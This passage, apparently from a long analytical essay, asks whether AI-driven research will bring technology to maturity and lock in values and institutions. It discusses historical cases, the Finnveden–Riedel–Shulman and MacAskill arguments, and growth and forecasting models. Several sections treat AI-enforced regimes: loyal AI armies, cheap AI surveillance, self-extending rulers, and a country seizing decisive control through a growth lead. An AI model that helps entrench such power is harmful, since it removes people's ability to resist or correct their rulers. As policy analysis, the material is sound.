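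| Cotra, interviewed by 80,000 Hours | 10,000 years' worth of progress | By 2050, with "a pretty good chance" | AI beats the best experts in the early 2030s and soon runs its own supply chain |
| *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* | AI software that rapidly improves itself | By 2050 at the latest | No breakthrough in AI methods, and a robot industry that doubles yearly |
| *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* | A million times today's research effort | 2075 | Robots start building copies of themselves on an asteroid in 2055 |

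These forecasts have different end points, and only the first two concern technologies that might be close to physical limits. The five-year figure comes from dividing 500 years of human research by 100, which assumes that experiments and construction would speed up as much as thinking. If even 5% of those 500 years were waiting that nobody could shorten, the research would take about 30 years.

Cotra's year or two allows even less time for delays. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring atom-by-atom manufacturing forward by years or decades. But they say even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because it would need time for experiments, new supply chains of specialized materials and regulatory approval. Genewein and colleagues add that a superintelligent system might not be able to reshape matter with tiny robots, cure ageing or enclose the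 Sun in solar collectors.

If such machines are impossible, a mature civilization would not have them either, and maturity would be closer than it looks. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) takes seriously the possibility that technology everywhere levels off at a fairly mundane stage, which could explain why nobody has detected aliens. It cites the flattening growth of the world's fastest supercomputers as a possible sign of a slowdown. This is thin evidence, because supercomputer rankings cover a small part of technology and AI has advanced very quickly in the meantime.

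The 10,000 years in Cotra's interview cover the change from the time of hunter-gatherers to today, which is less than it sounds because people made very little progress for most of that period. By Hanson's count, world output doubled about seven times under farming and has doubled about ten times under industry. At today's rate, those 17 doublings would take 255 years. Fitting them into the 24 years to 2050 would mean about ten years' worth of growth at today's rate every year, the same speed as a century in a decade. Hanson's 10,000 years of growth at the present rate contain almost forty times as many doublings.

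The twenty-year scenario goes into more detail about what might cause delay. Its author expects the first AI systems that can automate AI research to learn slowly, because they acquire deep skills only when somebody trains the next model, which takes weeks or months. Growth in computing power would slow down at about the same time as chipmakers ran short of equipment. The sequence is:

1. In 2028–2032, AI takes over the building of its own successors.
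2. In 2030–2034, robots become useful for most kinds of work.
3. By 2034–2039, manufacturers have converted their factories to make robots, and the robot industry can build as much computing power as human industry could.
4. By 2044–2050, ten yearly doublings have multiplied that capacity about a thousandfold.

Training rounds would then take a thousandth of the time, and breakthroughs in AI methods that might otherwise take centuries would take months. The author intends this as an upper bound and gives even odds that rapid self-improvement will begin by 2032. One commenter expected investors to pay for robots before they became profitable, as they have with data centres, which would bring the second and third steps forward by a few years.

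Either way, the scenario ends when AI starts to improve very fast, and most other research would remain to be done. But the delay before maturity might be shorter than after an early takeoff, because a vast robot industry would already exist to run experiments and build factories.

In the asteroid scenario, ten thousand robots land on Ceres in 2055 and double every year until 2065, then every six months. By 2075 there are ten trillion, along with ten trillion digital researchers. Research effort on Ceres would match that of today's human researchers in about 2065 and be a million times greater ten years later. By the method used for the table above, that decade would bring about 260 ordinary years of progress if adding researchers did not make each one less productive. That is about how long computing would take to reach Lloyd's limit at the ordinary pace. So computing could conceivably approach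 maturity by the late 2070s even if nothing dramatic happens before 2055, as long as thinking sets the pace of progress.

Cotra describes a mainstream view that 2050 will differ from today about as much as today differs from 2000. Its supporters point out that no invention of the past century pushed growth in the leading economies above about 2% a year. People who expect faster change reply that 2% is far above the growth rate in 3000 BC, perhaps 0.1%.

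### Whether most progress would come later

One could accept that progress will be very fast and still doubt that most of it will come early. Thinking causes progress, and a long-lived civilization will do nearly all its thinking after superintelligence arrives, so it seems odd to expect the first few decades to produce most of the results. Even if the amount of thinking per year stopped growing, people or machines could keep finding better ways to use it. Progress must slow as technology approaches physical limits, but getting there could take a very long time.

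How much this matters depends on how steeply returns fall. Suppose that in its first decades with superintelligence a civilization does a million times as much research as the world now does in a year, and that over the rest of its history it does a trillion times as much. If crowding does no harm, the idea production function gives about 270 ordinary years of progress for the early work and another 350 for everything afterwards. The later period would then account for more than 99.999% of the research but only about 57% of the progress. This calculation assumes that technology has no limits. If the limits were 250 ordinary years of progress away, the early work would be enough to reach them.

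These figures assume that ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate as in the past. Genewein and colleagues describe AI-driven progress as a race between growing research capacity and growing research costs, in which a small difference between the two growth rates eventually decides the outcome but is hard to measure near the start. Growth models can be just as sensitive. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that in some of them, growth goes to infinity if one exponent is above 1 and eventually levels off if it is even slightly below 1.

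The answer also depends on how one measures progress. If a computer's speed keeps doubling until it reaches its physical limit, the last doubling provides half of the total gain in operations per second, so most progress by this measure always comes at the end. Measured in doublings, that last step is one of about 130 between a laptop from 2000 and Lloyd's limit.

A similar choice affects the idea of an ordinary year. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity in many countries and periods has grown by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If productivity rose each year by 1% of its present level, it would be 3.5 times as high after 250 years, compared with 12 times as high under 1% compound growth. Estimates that assume compound growth may therefore predict that the economy as a whole will reach its limits much too soon. This problem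 affects Lloyd's 250-year figure less, because computing power has doubled at fairly regular intervals for decades.

We can't tell from either way of counting when the upheavals would end. Ten thousand small improvements in chip design may disturb a government less than the first cheap autonomous weapon, so the end date depends mostly on how early the disruptive inventions come.

### Whether invention could go on for ever

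The supply of inventions may have no end, as Caplan suspected. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that knowledge can keep growing without limit. The economist Martin Weitzman modelled invention as the recombination of existing ideas, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. A thousand ideas form about 500,000 pairs and a million form about 500 billion, not counting combinations of three or more.

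Vinding considers the same point about matter in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. A Go board has far more legal positions than the visible universe has atoms, so economic value might depend on how people arrange atoms and not on how many they have. Vinding replies that people pay for actual arrangements, such as a particular song or film, and get nothing from the number of other possible arrangements. That number will also be the same in ten thousand years, so it can't explain continued economic growth. And every exchange of goods or information uses energy, whose supply is limited.

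These replies concern economic growth, but the argument from maturity can be defended more simply, because endless variety is compatible with a ceiling on performance. Players will never run out of new games of Go, but none can do better than perfect play. Similarly, engineers could go on designing new missiles for a billion years without making one that flies faster than light or costs less than the energy needed to build it.

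That reply is strong for technologies that overturn an old order by being faster, cheaper or more powerful, but weaker for inventions that change who can talk to whom or who can organize without permission. The printing press helped to split the Church even though it combined movable type with an existing kind of screw press and did not approach any physical limit. A new arrangement of familiar parts might have a similar effect in a civilization with near-perfect engines and computers.

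Weitzman thought growth would be limited by people's ability to develop promising combinations of ideas into something usable, not by a shortage of combinations. Automated research would greatly increase that ability. Inventions would arrive faster at first, but if the number of important ones is finite, a civilization would also get through them sooner.

### The weaker condition

The argument therefore depends on civilization having found most of the technologies that could overturn a social order, though smaller inventions may continue indefinitely. Hanson's account of growth gives some reason to think such technologies are rare. He writes in IEEE Spectrum that most innovations leave the growth rate of their era unchanged, and only "a few exceedingly rare innovations" suddenly change everything.

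But Hanson was looking for inventions that changed the growth rate of the whole economy, and he lists writing and computers among those that did not, though both changed how rulers govern. Nuclear weapons barely affected world output, yet they transformed relations between the great powers. More inventions can upset a political order than Hanson counted, and nobody knows how many more.

"Most" is also a high standard here, because a single missed invention could be enough. A long period of calm would not prove that no such inventions remained. The farming economy grew at a roughly steady rate for several thousand years before the Industrial Revolution, and someone living near the end of that period could reasonably have concluded that the important discoveries were over. An automated civilization might have better grounds for confidence if it had searched systematically through the possible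 weapons and forms of surveillance.

AI would have to be among the technologies that had stopped changing much, and by Davidson's estimates it is still very far from that point. Civilization could meet the weaker condition well before full maturity, because it does not require machines that use the Sun's whole output or match Lloyd's billion-degree computer. If automated research made 10 to 30 ordinary years of progress each year, meeting it could take a few decades, provided that the disruptive inventions lie within the next few hundred ordinary years of progress and that experiments and construction do not slow the search too much.

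## Whether the end of invention would fix values and institutions

If civilization finds most of the technologies that could overturn a social order, one cause of social change will be gone. How much stability would follow depends on how much technology caused past changes in wealth, military power and belief. Economists have tried to measure this for printing and gunpowder.

### Printing and gunpowder

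Johannes Gutenberg built Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press, and printers had produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than scribes had copied in the previous thousand years. Better paper-making and oil-based ink helped cut the price of a book by about 85%. When Martin Luther attacked the Church's practices in 1517, printers in several cities published his theses, and by 1520 his 30 publications had sold over 300,000 copies. Priests and scholars preached his ideas from their own pulpits. City councils, some of whose members wanted the Church's property, invited more such preachers.

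Literate and independent cities might have bought presses and turned Protestant even if neither caused the other. To test this, Rubin (2012, *Printing and Protestants*) used each city's distance from Mainz, because presses spread outward from there in rough circles and distance should not by itself affect a city's religion. Rubin estimates that having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, but only 29 points more likely by 1600. In the final article, Rubin (2014) gives 29 points as a minimum. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021, *A time to print, a time to reform*) also find that the press helped the Reformation spread.

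The effect may have faded because politics had more to do with whether a city stayed Protestant. Nor was the press the only cause, since the Ottoman threat in the east had led the pope and the emperor to make concessions to the reformers. The change in belief then affected wealth. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman found that the Reformation caused "rapid economic secularization" in Germany, according to Acton Institute's *Did the Reformation lead to 'economic secularization'?*

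Gunpowder changed politics by making defence expensive. Cannon spread through Europe after 1400, and fortresses that had withstood a year's siege could fall within hours. Italian engineers responded by building earthen ramparts faced in brick, which could survive cannon fire but were very expensive. Soldiers needed training with firearms, so rulers began to keep standing armies. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, studied 374 battles and found that money became increasingly important for winning.

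Rulers who could raise taxes built strong states, and the others fell behind. Between 1500 and 1780, English taxes per head rose tenfold relative to wages, while Ottoman taxes fell slightly. Poland's revenue fell from half of England's to 5%, because reforms needed the unanimous consent of an assembly of nobles. By 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country. An earlier version of the paper, by Voth and Gennaioli, describes how Europe's hundreds of statelets gave way to a handful of centralized states. Mangini and Petroff (2022), in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation*, point out that if small states had formed alliances instead of merging, cities far from the border could have left defence spending to those near it.

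Medieval Europe had fought many wars without building strong states, which suggests that guns mattered as well as fighting. But England and Poland both had guns, and the difference between them was whether their rulers could collect taxes. The process was also slow, and almost four hundred years passed between the spread of cannon and the end of Poland. Upheavals could likewise continue long after the last important invention, although a civilization full of AI would presumably adapt faster than early modern Europe.

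### Three conditions for a lasting order

A set of values and institutions can last only if its supporters have the means to preserve it, someone with power wants to preserve it, and no disruption is strong enough to end it. Technological maturity directly meets only part of the third condition, because it rules out disruption by new technology but not by war, rebellion or persuasion. A mature civilization could build very durable institutions, but someone would still have to decide to build them.

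Many people might want to make certain values or institutions permanent. In their essay for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention dictators who hoped to control the distant future, but also libertarians who might want permanent limits on interference with individual freedom. Others may think certain weapons must never be used. A very rich civilization could provide such guarantees without giving up much else.

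Karnofsky describes how technological maturity could make some governments more inclined to keep things as they are. Most governments today try to improve their citizens' lives, which gives them a reason to keep changing things. That reason could weaken once little is left to improve.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also argue that a society becomes more likely to have stabilized as time passes. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of entering a state that it will never leave, the chance that it has done so is 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. This assumes that such permanent states exist and that the yearly chance doesn't shrink towards zero, and a sceptic could deny both. On the second point, the three reply that a society which had made all such states permanently unlikely would already have stabilized something about itself.

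### What ended earlier regimes

To show that past instability need not continue, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list the main reasons why governments have failed to last. Maturity deals with only some of them:

| Cause of instability | Example | Would maturity remove it? | What else could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | Only where it depends on a new weapon | A dominant power, or defences that reliably beat attackers |
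| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist policy in the Soviet Union and China | No, though a mature society could probably cure ageing | Immortal rulers, or AI systems that people can copy and restore |
| New technology | Farming favoured hierarchy | Yes | A power so dominant that no invention could help its rivals enough |
| Social change | New religions won converts | Only where new technology causes it | AI-run institutions with fixed goals |
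| Rebellion | Armies joined coups | No | Loyal AI soldiers and officials, and overwhelming force |

The evidence on ageing is mixed. Caplan thinks that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because many dictators lose power long before old age would have removed them, while those who die in office may leave power to people with different ideas.

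Foreign pressure can undo even a successful ban on a known technology. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but its government wanted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853, when guns were already centuries old. A technologically mature world with several independent powers could face the same problem if one of them began to use a technology the others had agreed not to use.

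Rebellion has been hard to prevent because every ruler has needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A regime whose army and police were AI systems that shared its goals would not depend on anyone's consent. It could also afford to watch people closely. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching one person all the time would have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has fallen between 6- and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the yearly cost would fall to between $1 and $2,400 after twenty years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think far less surveillance would probably be enough, because the regime would mainly need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

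A regime like this might not have to wait for technological maturity. If one coalition already had overwhelming force and as many loyal AI systems as it wanted, it could adopt any new invention itself, and a powerless faction would be unlikely to gain enough from the invention to win.

### Storing a constitution and interpreting it

MacAskill describes how a dominant government could try to make its constitution permanent. It would train an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then put that system in charge of the army and police. It would keep copies in many places and periodically reload the original to check whether the versions in use had drifted from their goals.

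The storage part of this plan is fairly easy because computers can compare digital copies and repair them. To see how well this works, assume that each copy has a 1% chance per year of going wrong without anyone noticing, and that damage to one copy makes damage to another no more likely. Once a year, a program compares the copies and restores any that differ from the majority. If the record counts as lost whenever most copies go wrong in the same year, the risks are:

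| Number of copies | Chance of loss in one year | Chance of loss in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically certain |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 | practically certain |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 | over 99.99% |
| 11 | about 1 in 2.3 billion | about 0.04% |

Each additional pair of copies cuts the yearly risk by a factor of about thirty. Modern error-correcting codes can give the same protection with much less storage than complete copies. Repetition can also protect calculations. Several machines perform each step, and the most common answer is used in the next step. The extra hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

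The risks are this small only if the copies fail independently. If a war or a fault in the comparison program damaged most of the copies at the same time once every ten thousand years on average, the yearly risk would never fall below 1 in 10,000, however many copies there were. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy a well-copied institution. They do not expect the catastrophe to be natural. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years, and AI systems could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

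Extra copies of the constitution help much less in deciding what it means. Suppose it gives every person one vote, and a citizen makes a million digital copies of himself the night before an election. Even if all eleven archives hold the same sentence, that sentence doesn't settle whether the digital copies can vote. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of the Bible, which has too little detail for anyone to know what its writers would have thought about later technologies. A stored mind could answer such questions. MacAskill compares reloading the original AI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

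But copies of the original judge would need to learn a great deal about the modern world before they could judge a case about digital voters, and their verdict might depend on how they learned it. To reduce this problem, the institution could wake many copies, present the evidence to each in a different order and compare their verdicts. Less informed copies could also question better informed ones.

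This would catch verdicts that depended on how the case happened to be presented, but not a bad argument that convinced every copy, because identical minds tend to make the same mistakes. It may also be unclear what counts as a mistake. If a judge changes position after learning something new, its original values may have drifted, or it may have applied them correctly to a changed world.

An institution that feared drift enough could keep its judges away from troublesome arguments, or even stop all progress in philosophy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They are less sure of this than of storage, and they say they can't identify every possible source of drift. The plan also requires AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intended, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee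 that. Technological maturity would make the constitution somewhat easier to interpret, because judges would face fewer inventions that its drafters hadn't foreseen.

### Fewer surprises, more choices

A mature civilization would have more choices than any civilization before it, even if it faced few surprises. Its people could redesign their descendants, cure ageing or restore it, and replace one form of government with another, using methods they already understood.

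Rulers would benefit from the end of invention because no new technology could surprise them, so they could prepare for every weapon and every means of organizing a revolt. But technological maturity would not stop people from wanting something different. If the rulers lost faith in their own constitution, they would have powerful technology to help them replace it.

Values have also changed greatly when technology was changing very slowly. A Happier World, a video series, describes how Confucianism arose in ancient China during a period of philosophical experiment known as the Hundred Schools of Thought. Christianity grew from a small sect into the official religion of the Roman Empire in about 350 years. At Hanson's estimated pace for the farming era, the world economy would have grown by roughly 30% in that time. It now grows that much in about eight years. Within a century or so of Muhammad's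 death in 632, Muslim armies had conquered lands from Spain to Central Asia without any major new weapon. Existing technology still played a part, since Christian missionaries travelled on Roman roads.

One reply is that these changes happened only because rulers were mortal and had imperfect control. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. The official religion changed because Mary died and her successor disagreed with her. An immortal queen with a reliable informer in every parish might have kept England Catholic. Even medieval rulers sometimes stamped out a belief. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

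This is a good reply where rulers resisted the new belief, but some rulers adopted it themselves. The emperor Constantine was already in power when he turned to Christianity, so a cure for ageing would not have prevented the change. MacAskill thinks future technology might prevent such changes, because people may become able to edit their own beliefs, and a religious zealot could then choose to be certain for ever. But a ruler would have to make that choice before doubts set in, and many people would not want to lose the ability to change their minds.

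MacAskill sees a broader historical pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" and compares present society to molten glass that may soon set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls this pattern contentious. The history of religion has examples both for and against it. Confucianism lasted for more than two thousand years, but the Roman state replaced its beliefs with those of a sect it had persecuted.

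### Competition and drift

Karnofsky's doubts mostly concern competition. He calls his original discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident about it. He expects technology to reduce most of the old causes of change, including ageing, natural disasters and governments' inability to track everything that happens in their territory. But a government with perfect control at home can still be attacked from abroad, and he sees no particular reason why better technology would change that.

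He gives three reasons why competition might end anyway. A country that automated research a few months before its rivals might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead and take control. The great powers might see this danger and agree to divide up the galaxy. Settlements in space might also be easier to defend than to attack. The first reason depends on how quickly a country can turn inventions into weapons, since one that was still building factories would not yet have a centuries-long lead on the battlefield.

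An agreement between powers would be hard to enforce by ordinary means, because each side would worry that the other might cheat later. MacAskill suggests a treaty enforced by AI systems. Each country would build its military and police AI to obey the treaty and let the other inspect those systems. This would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally than anyone has today.

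If competition did continue, the end of invention could make it more powerful. Assadi argues this in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, starting with the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farming societies tended to win fights over territory. Nearly everyone ended up farming, although nobody had chosen this for humanity. In recent history, technology has changed too fast for any set of institutions to emerge as the most competitive and spread everywhere. Once technology stopped changing, the most competitive institutions would have enough time to spread.

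Competition might produce an extremely stable result, but that result would fit the argument from maturity poorly. Whatever competition rewarded would last, and the values of the people in power at the start might make little difference. Karnofsky describes a version of this future in which the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings fill the galaxy. The main choice left to earlier generations would be whether to allow that competition.

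Assadi names three things that could prevent unchecked competition: a world government, strong cooperation between states, or a strong advantage for defenders. If each had an even chance of arising when the ones before it had failed, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none would arise. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows that dismissing unchecked competition requires being very confident that at least one of the three will arise.

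Hanson goes further and doubts that immortality would stabilize values even within one organization. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely yet often change their values, and that software, which is also immortal, still rots. Immortality does not lead to a single ruler either, since a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects distant descendants to live in fragmented societies with slow innovation, where behaviour stays closer to what helps them survive.

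Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. A firm changes partly because new people replace its founders, but an institution that can reload its original staff need not change this way. Old software usually stops working because the machines and other programs around it change. It still works if someone preserves a copy of its original environment, and at technological maturity that environment would change less anyway.

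Hanson's point that individuals change their values over a lifetime is harder to answer. An AI system that learns from experience might change its values too, and resetting it to undo the change would also erase what it had learned. His doubts about a takeover are also harder to dismiss, because most methods of preventing drift assume that a single institution already faces no outside threats. He notes that even such an institution would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that exception, but a billion years of stability would be more than enough for their argument.

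Hanson also thinks MacAskill's remedy could cause the problem it is meant to prevent. MacAskill wants humanity to reflect for a long time before making permanent choices, and to limit competition between values in the meantime. A central authority strong enough to enforce this could lock in its own values instead. MacAskill acknowledges that preventing a thorough lock-in may itself require locking in some institutions first. Neither explains how to create such an authority and ensure that it later gives up its power.

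### Power that extends itself

A government could last a million years without planning that far ahead. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can ensure only that they will probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, then those twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose the government has a 90% chance of surviving each of these terms. Because the terms keep doubling, seventeen of them cover a million years, and the government has about a 17% chance of surviving them all. If it instead had to renew its power every ten years with the same 90% chance, it would last only about a century on average. If the terms doubled and its chance of failure halved each time, from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%, it would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. The outcome depends on whether holding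 power makes the next, longer term easier to secure. In the past it often has not, because rulers aged, allies turned on them and neighbours invaded.

Leaders would have a strong motive to keep power. Power helps people protect whatever they value, and leaders who could live indefinitely would also have a selfish reason to keep it. They might begin with modest aims, such as surveillance to prevent attacks with engineered diseases, and find that the same system made their own position safer. They could also put off deciding which values to make permanent, as long as they stayed in control.

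MacAskill even thinks the framers of the American constitution may already have done something like this. Their liberal ideas have survived in recognizable form for about 250 years. If the United States led the development of superintelligence and built AI-run institutions on those ideas, the constitution would have shaped the very long-run future, even though its framers had none of the technology that would make its influence permanent.

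Leaders who can use their power to extend their rule could therefore determine the long-run future well before technological maturity. But automated research would be producing new weapons and new means of persuasion fastest during the first ten-year term, so the leaders would be trying to secure their position when inventions were most likely to overturn it.

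## How compressed change affects decisions, and whether to slow it

Leaders trying to secure their position in those first ten years would have to decide quickly, and so would anyone trying to stop them. If technological maturity takes twenty years to arrive, one generation will decide what becomes permanent, using institutions designed for slower change. A two-term American president would be in office for 40% of that time. If it took a thousand years, about forty generations would have a say, and each could correct some of its parents' mistakes.

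### The accelerated century

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything people discovered between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months and ends with atomic bombs. As the colonial empires break up, thirty new states write their constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

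The figure of 31 hours comes from dividing the real crisis's thirteen days by ten, but faster research would not shorten a crisis in that way. The crisis's length depended on how fast ships sailed and how long governments took to exchange messages and make decisions. Faster research would more reliably make crises more frequent. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the world would have had more than one nuclear close call a year at ten times the historical pace. The same few officials would have had to deal with one after another.

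They also point out that if everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. The harm comes from uneven acceleration, because people do not think, learn or negotiate any faster when technology speeds up. In their second thought experiment, which shows this better, technology develops between 1925 and 2025 exactly as it did, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

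Treaties show how large the mismatch could be. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb. If technology made ten ordinary years of progress every year, a treaty that took equally long would open for signature after 230 years' worth of progress. A four-year presidential term would span 40 years' worth. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies setting the pace of AI progress, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree.

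Governments can move quickly in an emergency. The US Congress declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But that decision was simple, and nearly everyone agreed on it. Deciding what legal rights digital minds should have would be complicated and controversial.

Defences may also speed up less than threats. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus spreads on its own, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, shipped and injected into each person. They expect less of a mismatch in computer security, where attack and defence are both largely software.

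MacAskill and Moorhouse argue only that people would handle the same problems less well if they had a tenth of the time. They do not claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress, and none of this proves that it is. The last century was full of disasters, but it left people richer and freer.

### The order of inventions

If the completion conjecture is right, civilization will eventually obtain every important capability, but the order in which they arrive can still determine who ends up in control. Suppose two rival states are each trying to build a weapon that would let its first owner disarm the other. Meanwhile, scientists are looking for a reliable way for each state to verify that the other's laboratories and military AI comply with a treaty. A mature civilization would have both inventions, but which came first could determine whether one state gained control over the other.

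If verification arrives first, the two states can agree to give up the race and share power. If each thinks it has an even chance of winning, and values extra power less the more it already has, both will prefer an equal split. For example, if the value of a share is proportional to its square root, half of all power is worth 71% as much as all of it, while an even chance of getting everything is worth only 50%. A state would then refuse the split only if it were more than 71% sure of winning. Both can stop safely because each can check that the other has stopped.

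If the weapon arrives before verification, neither state dares to stop while the other might be cheating, even though both would prefer to share. One of them wins and no longer has any reason to share. When verification arrives a few years later, the winner uses it to make sure the loser never rearms.

The example assumes that both governments would prefer a secure share of the world to a chance at controlling all of it. A ruler who values half the world exactly half as much as the whole gains nothing from the treaty, and a fanatic might prefer to gamble.

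Faster progress also shortens the time between inventions. If verification would arrive ten years before the weapon at today's pace, the states would have only one year to negotiate at ten times that pace. So getting the inventions in the right order may not be enough. But governments and companies have some influence over the order through the projects they fund, and during very fast progress, bringing verification forward by a few months might be decisive.

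The safest order in which to develop technologies isn't always obvious. Even missile defence can be dangerous, because a state with a perfect shield could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, and rivals who saw the shield coming might attack before it was ready. Verification carries a risk too, since AI systems that could reliably enforce a treaty might enforce it for ever, even if both sides came to regret it.

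### How a short lead grows

A small lead matters more when growth keeps accelerating. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one country starts with 60% of the world's output and grows by 10% a year at first. The rest of the world trades as a single bloc, starts with 40% and so grows by 6.7% a year.

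| Year | Leader's output | Rivals' output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The rivals are always five years behind the leader. In year 5 they produce 60, as the leader did at the start, and they would reach 6,000 in year 14.9. Their share of world output eventually falls almost to zero, because the leader grows so much during the five-year lag. Under ordinary exponential growth, the same lag would leave their share constant.

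The equation implies infinite output in year 10, so it must stop being accurate before then. A ceiling on technology would help the rivals. Once the leader had nothing left to invent, the rivals could catch up in knowledge within about five years, if the leader let them. The leader's advantage would be greatest during the approach to maturity, so the leader would have a reason to make it permanent before reaching maturity. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals who expected a modest lead to become decisive might threaten or attack the leader first.

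Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if every economy followed this equation and the other countries traded with one another, they would outgrow the United States. To pull away, a country would need more than half of world output. AI could increase the share of the country that develops it by enough to reach that level. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

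Copying is a more serious obstacle. An American AI company would make the most money by selling its services wherever there are factories and workers, so many of the first advanced robots might be built in Germany, where German engineers could take them apart and copy them. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. But copying depends partly on human spies, engineers and managers, who would not work ten times faster just because the leader's research sped up that much. During very rapid growth, a five-year delay in copying that would be tolerable today could be ruinous for the countries that are behind.

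### AI as an adviser

AI might improve decisions as fast as it improves weapons. A minister could have AI advisers that draw on every relevant study, forecast the results of each option and answer as many questions as the minister has. Negotiators could give AI delegates both sides' secrets, have them work out a deal, and then have everything except the terms erased from the delegates' memory. There is some evidence that AI can help people reason. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months.

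However, people still have to understand AI advice and agree to act on it, and they may not be able to get it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, procurement and secrecy rules made it hard for British and American civil servants working on sensitive subjects to use the best models. Politicians who choose their advisers for loyalty may also want AI advisers to be loyal.

AI may also learn good judgement more slowly than engineering, because nobody can quickly check whether a judgement was right. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models AI research on the assumption that AI learns to predict which small experiments will work at full scale six times faster than it learns to judge whether a test measures anything of real value. Under that assumption, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. The factor of six is a guess. If something similar is true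 of political judgement, governments would have about twenty more months to prepare, but during that time AI would be better at designing weapons than at advising governments.

A government would also need grounds for trusting the advice. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister it knew of no method for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. AI advice will probably make decisions better than they would be without it, but that doesn't mean decisions will improve as fast as the problems get harder.

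### Which decisions can wait

If good advice is coming, it makes sense to leave some questions until it arrives. Chemists who expect AI to transform drug discovery gain little by searching harder for drugs by hand today. MacAskill and Moorhouse see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for ways of reshaping people's preferences, because they expect both to come late. Governments could also agree to ban settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now and decide how to divide the stars when they understand the question better, but they would have to agree before the first launch.

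Other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. Someone might use AI well short of superintelligence to seize control of a government, and any superintelligent system built later would then work for that person. Engineered diseases and mass persuasion could also come early. Institutions also take time to prepare, and the politicians and executives in charge when progress speeds up will often have taken office years before.

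Some agreements are possible only while power is still shared and nobody knows who will win, because a side that has already won has no reason to sign. The United States and China could promise now that whichever of them develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. The shares need not be equal. With the square-root values used above, a country that thought it had an 80% chance of winning all power would prefer a guaranteed 80% of it to taking that chance, and its rival would prefer a guaranteed 20% to a 20% chance of winning everything.

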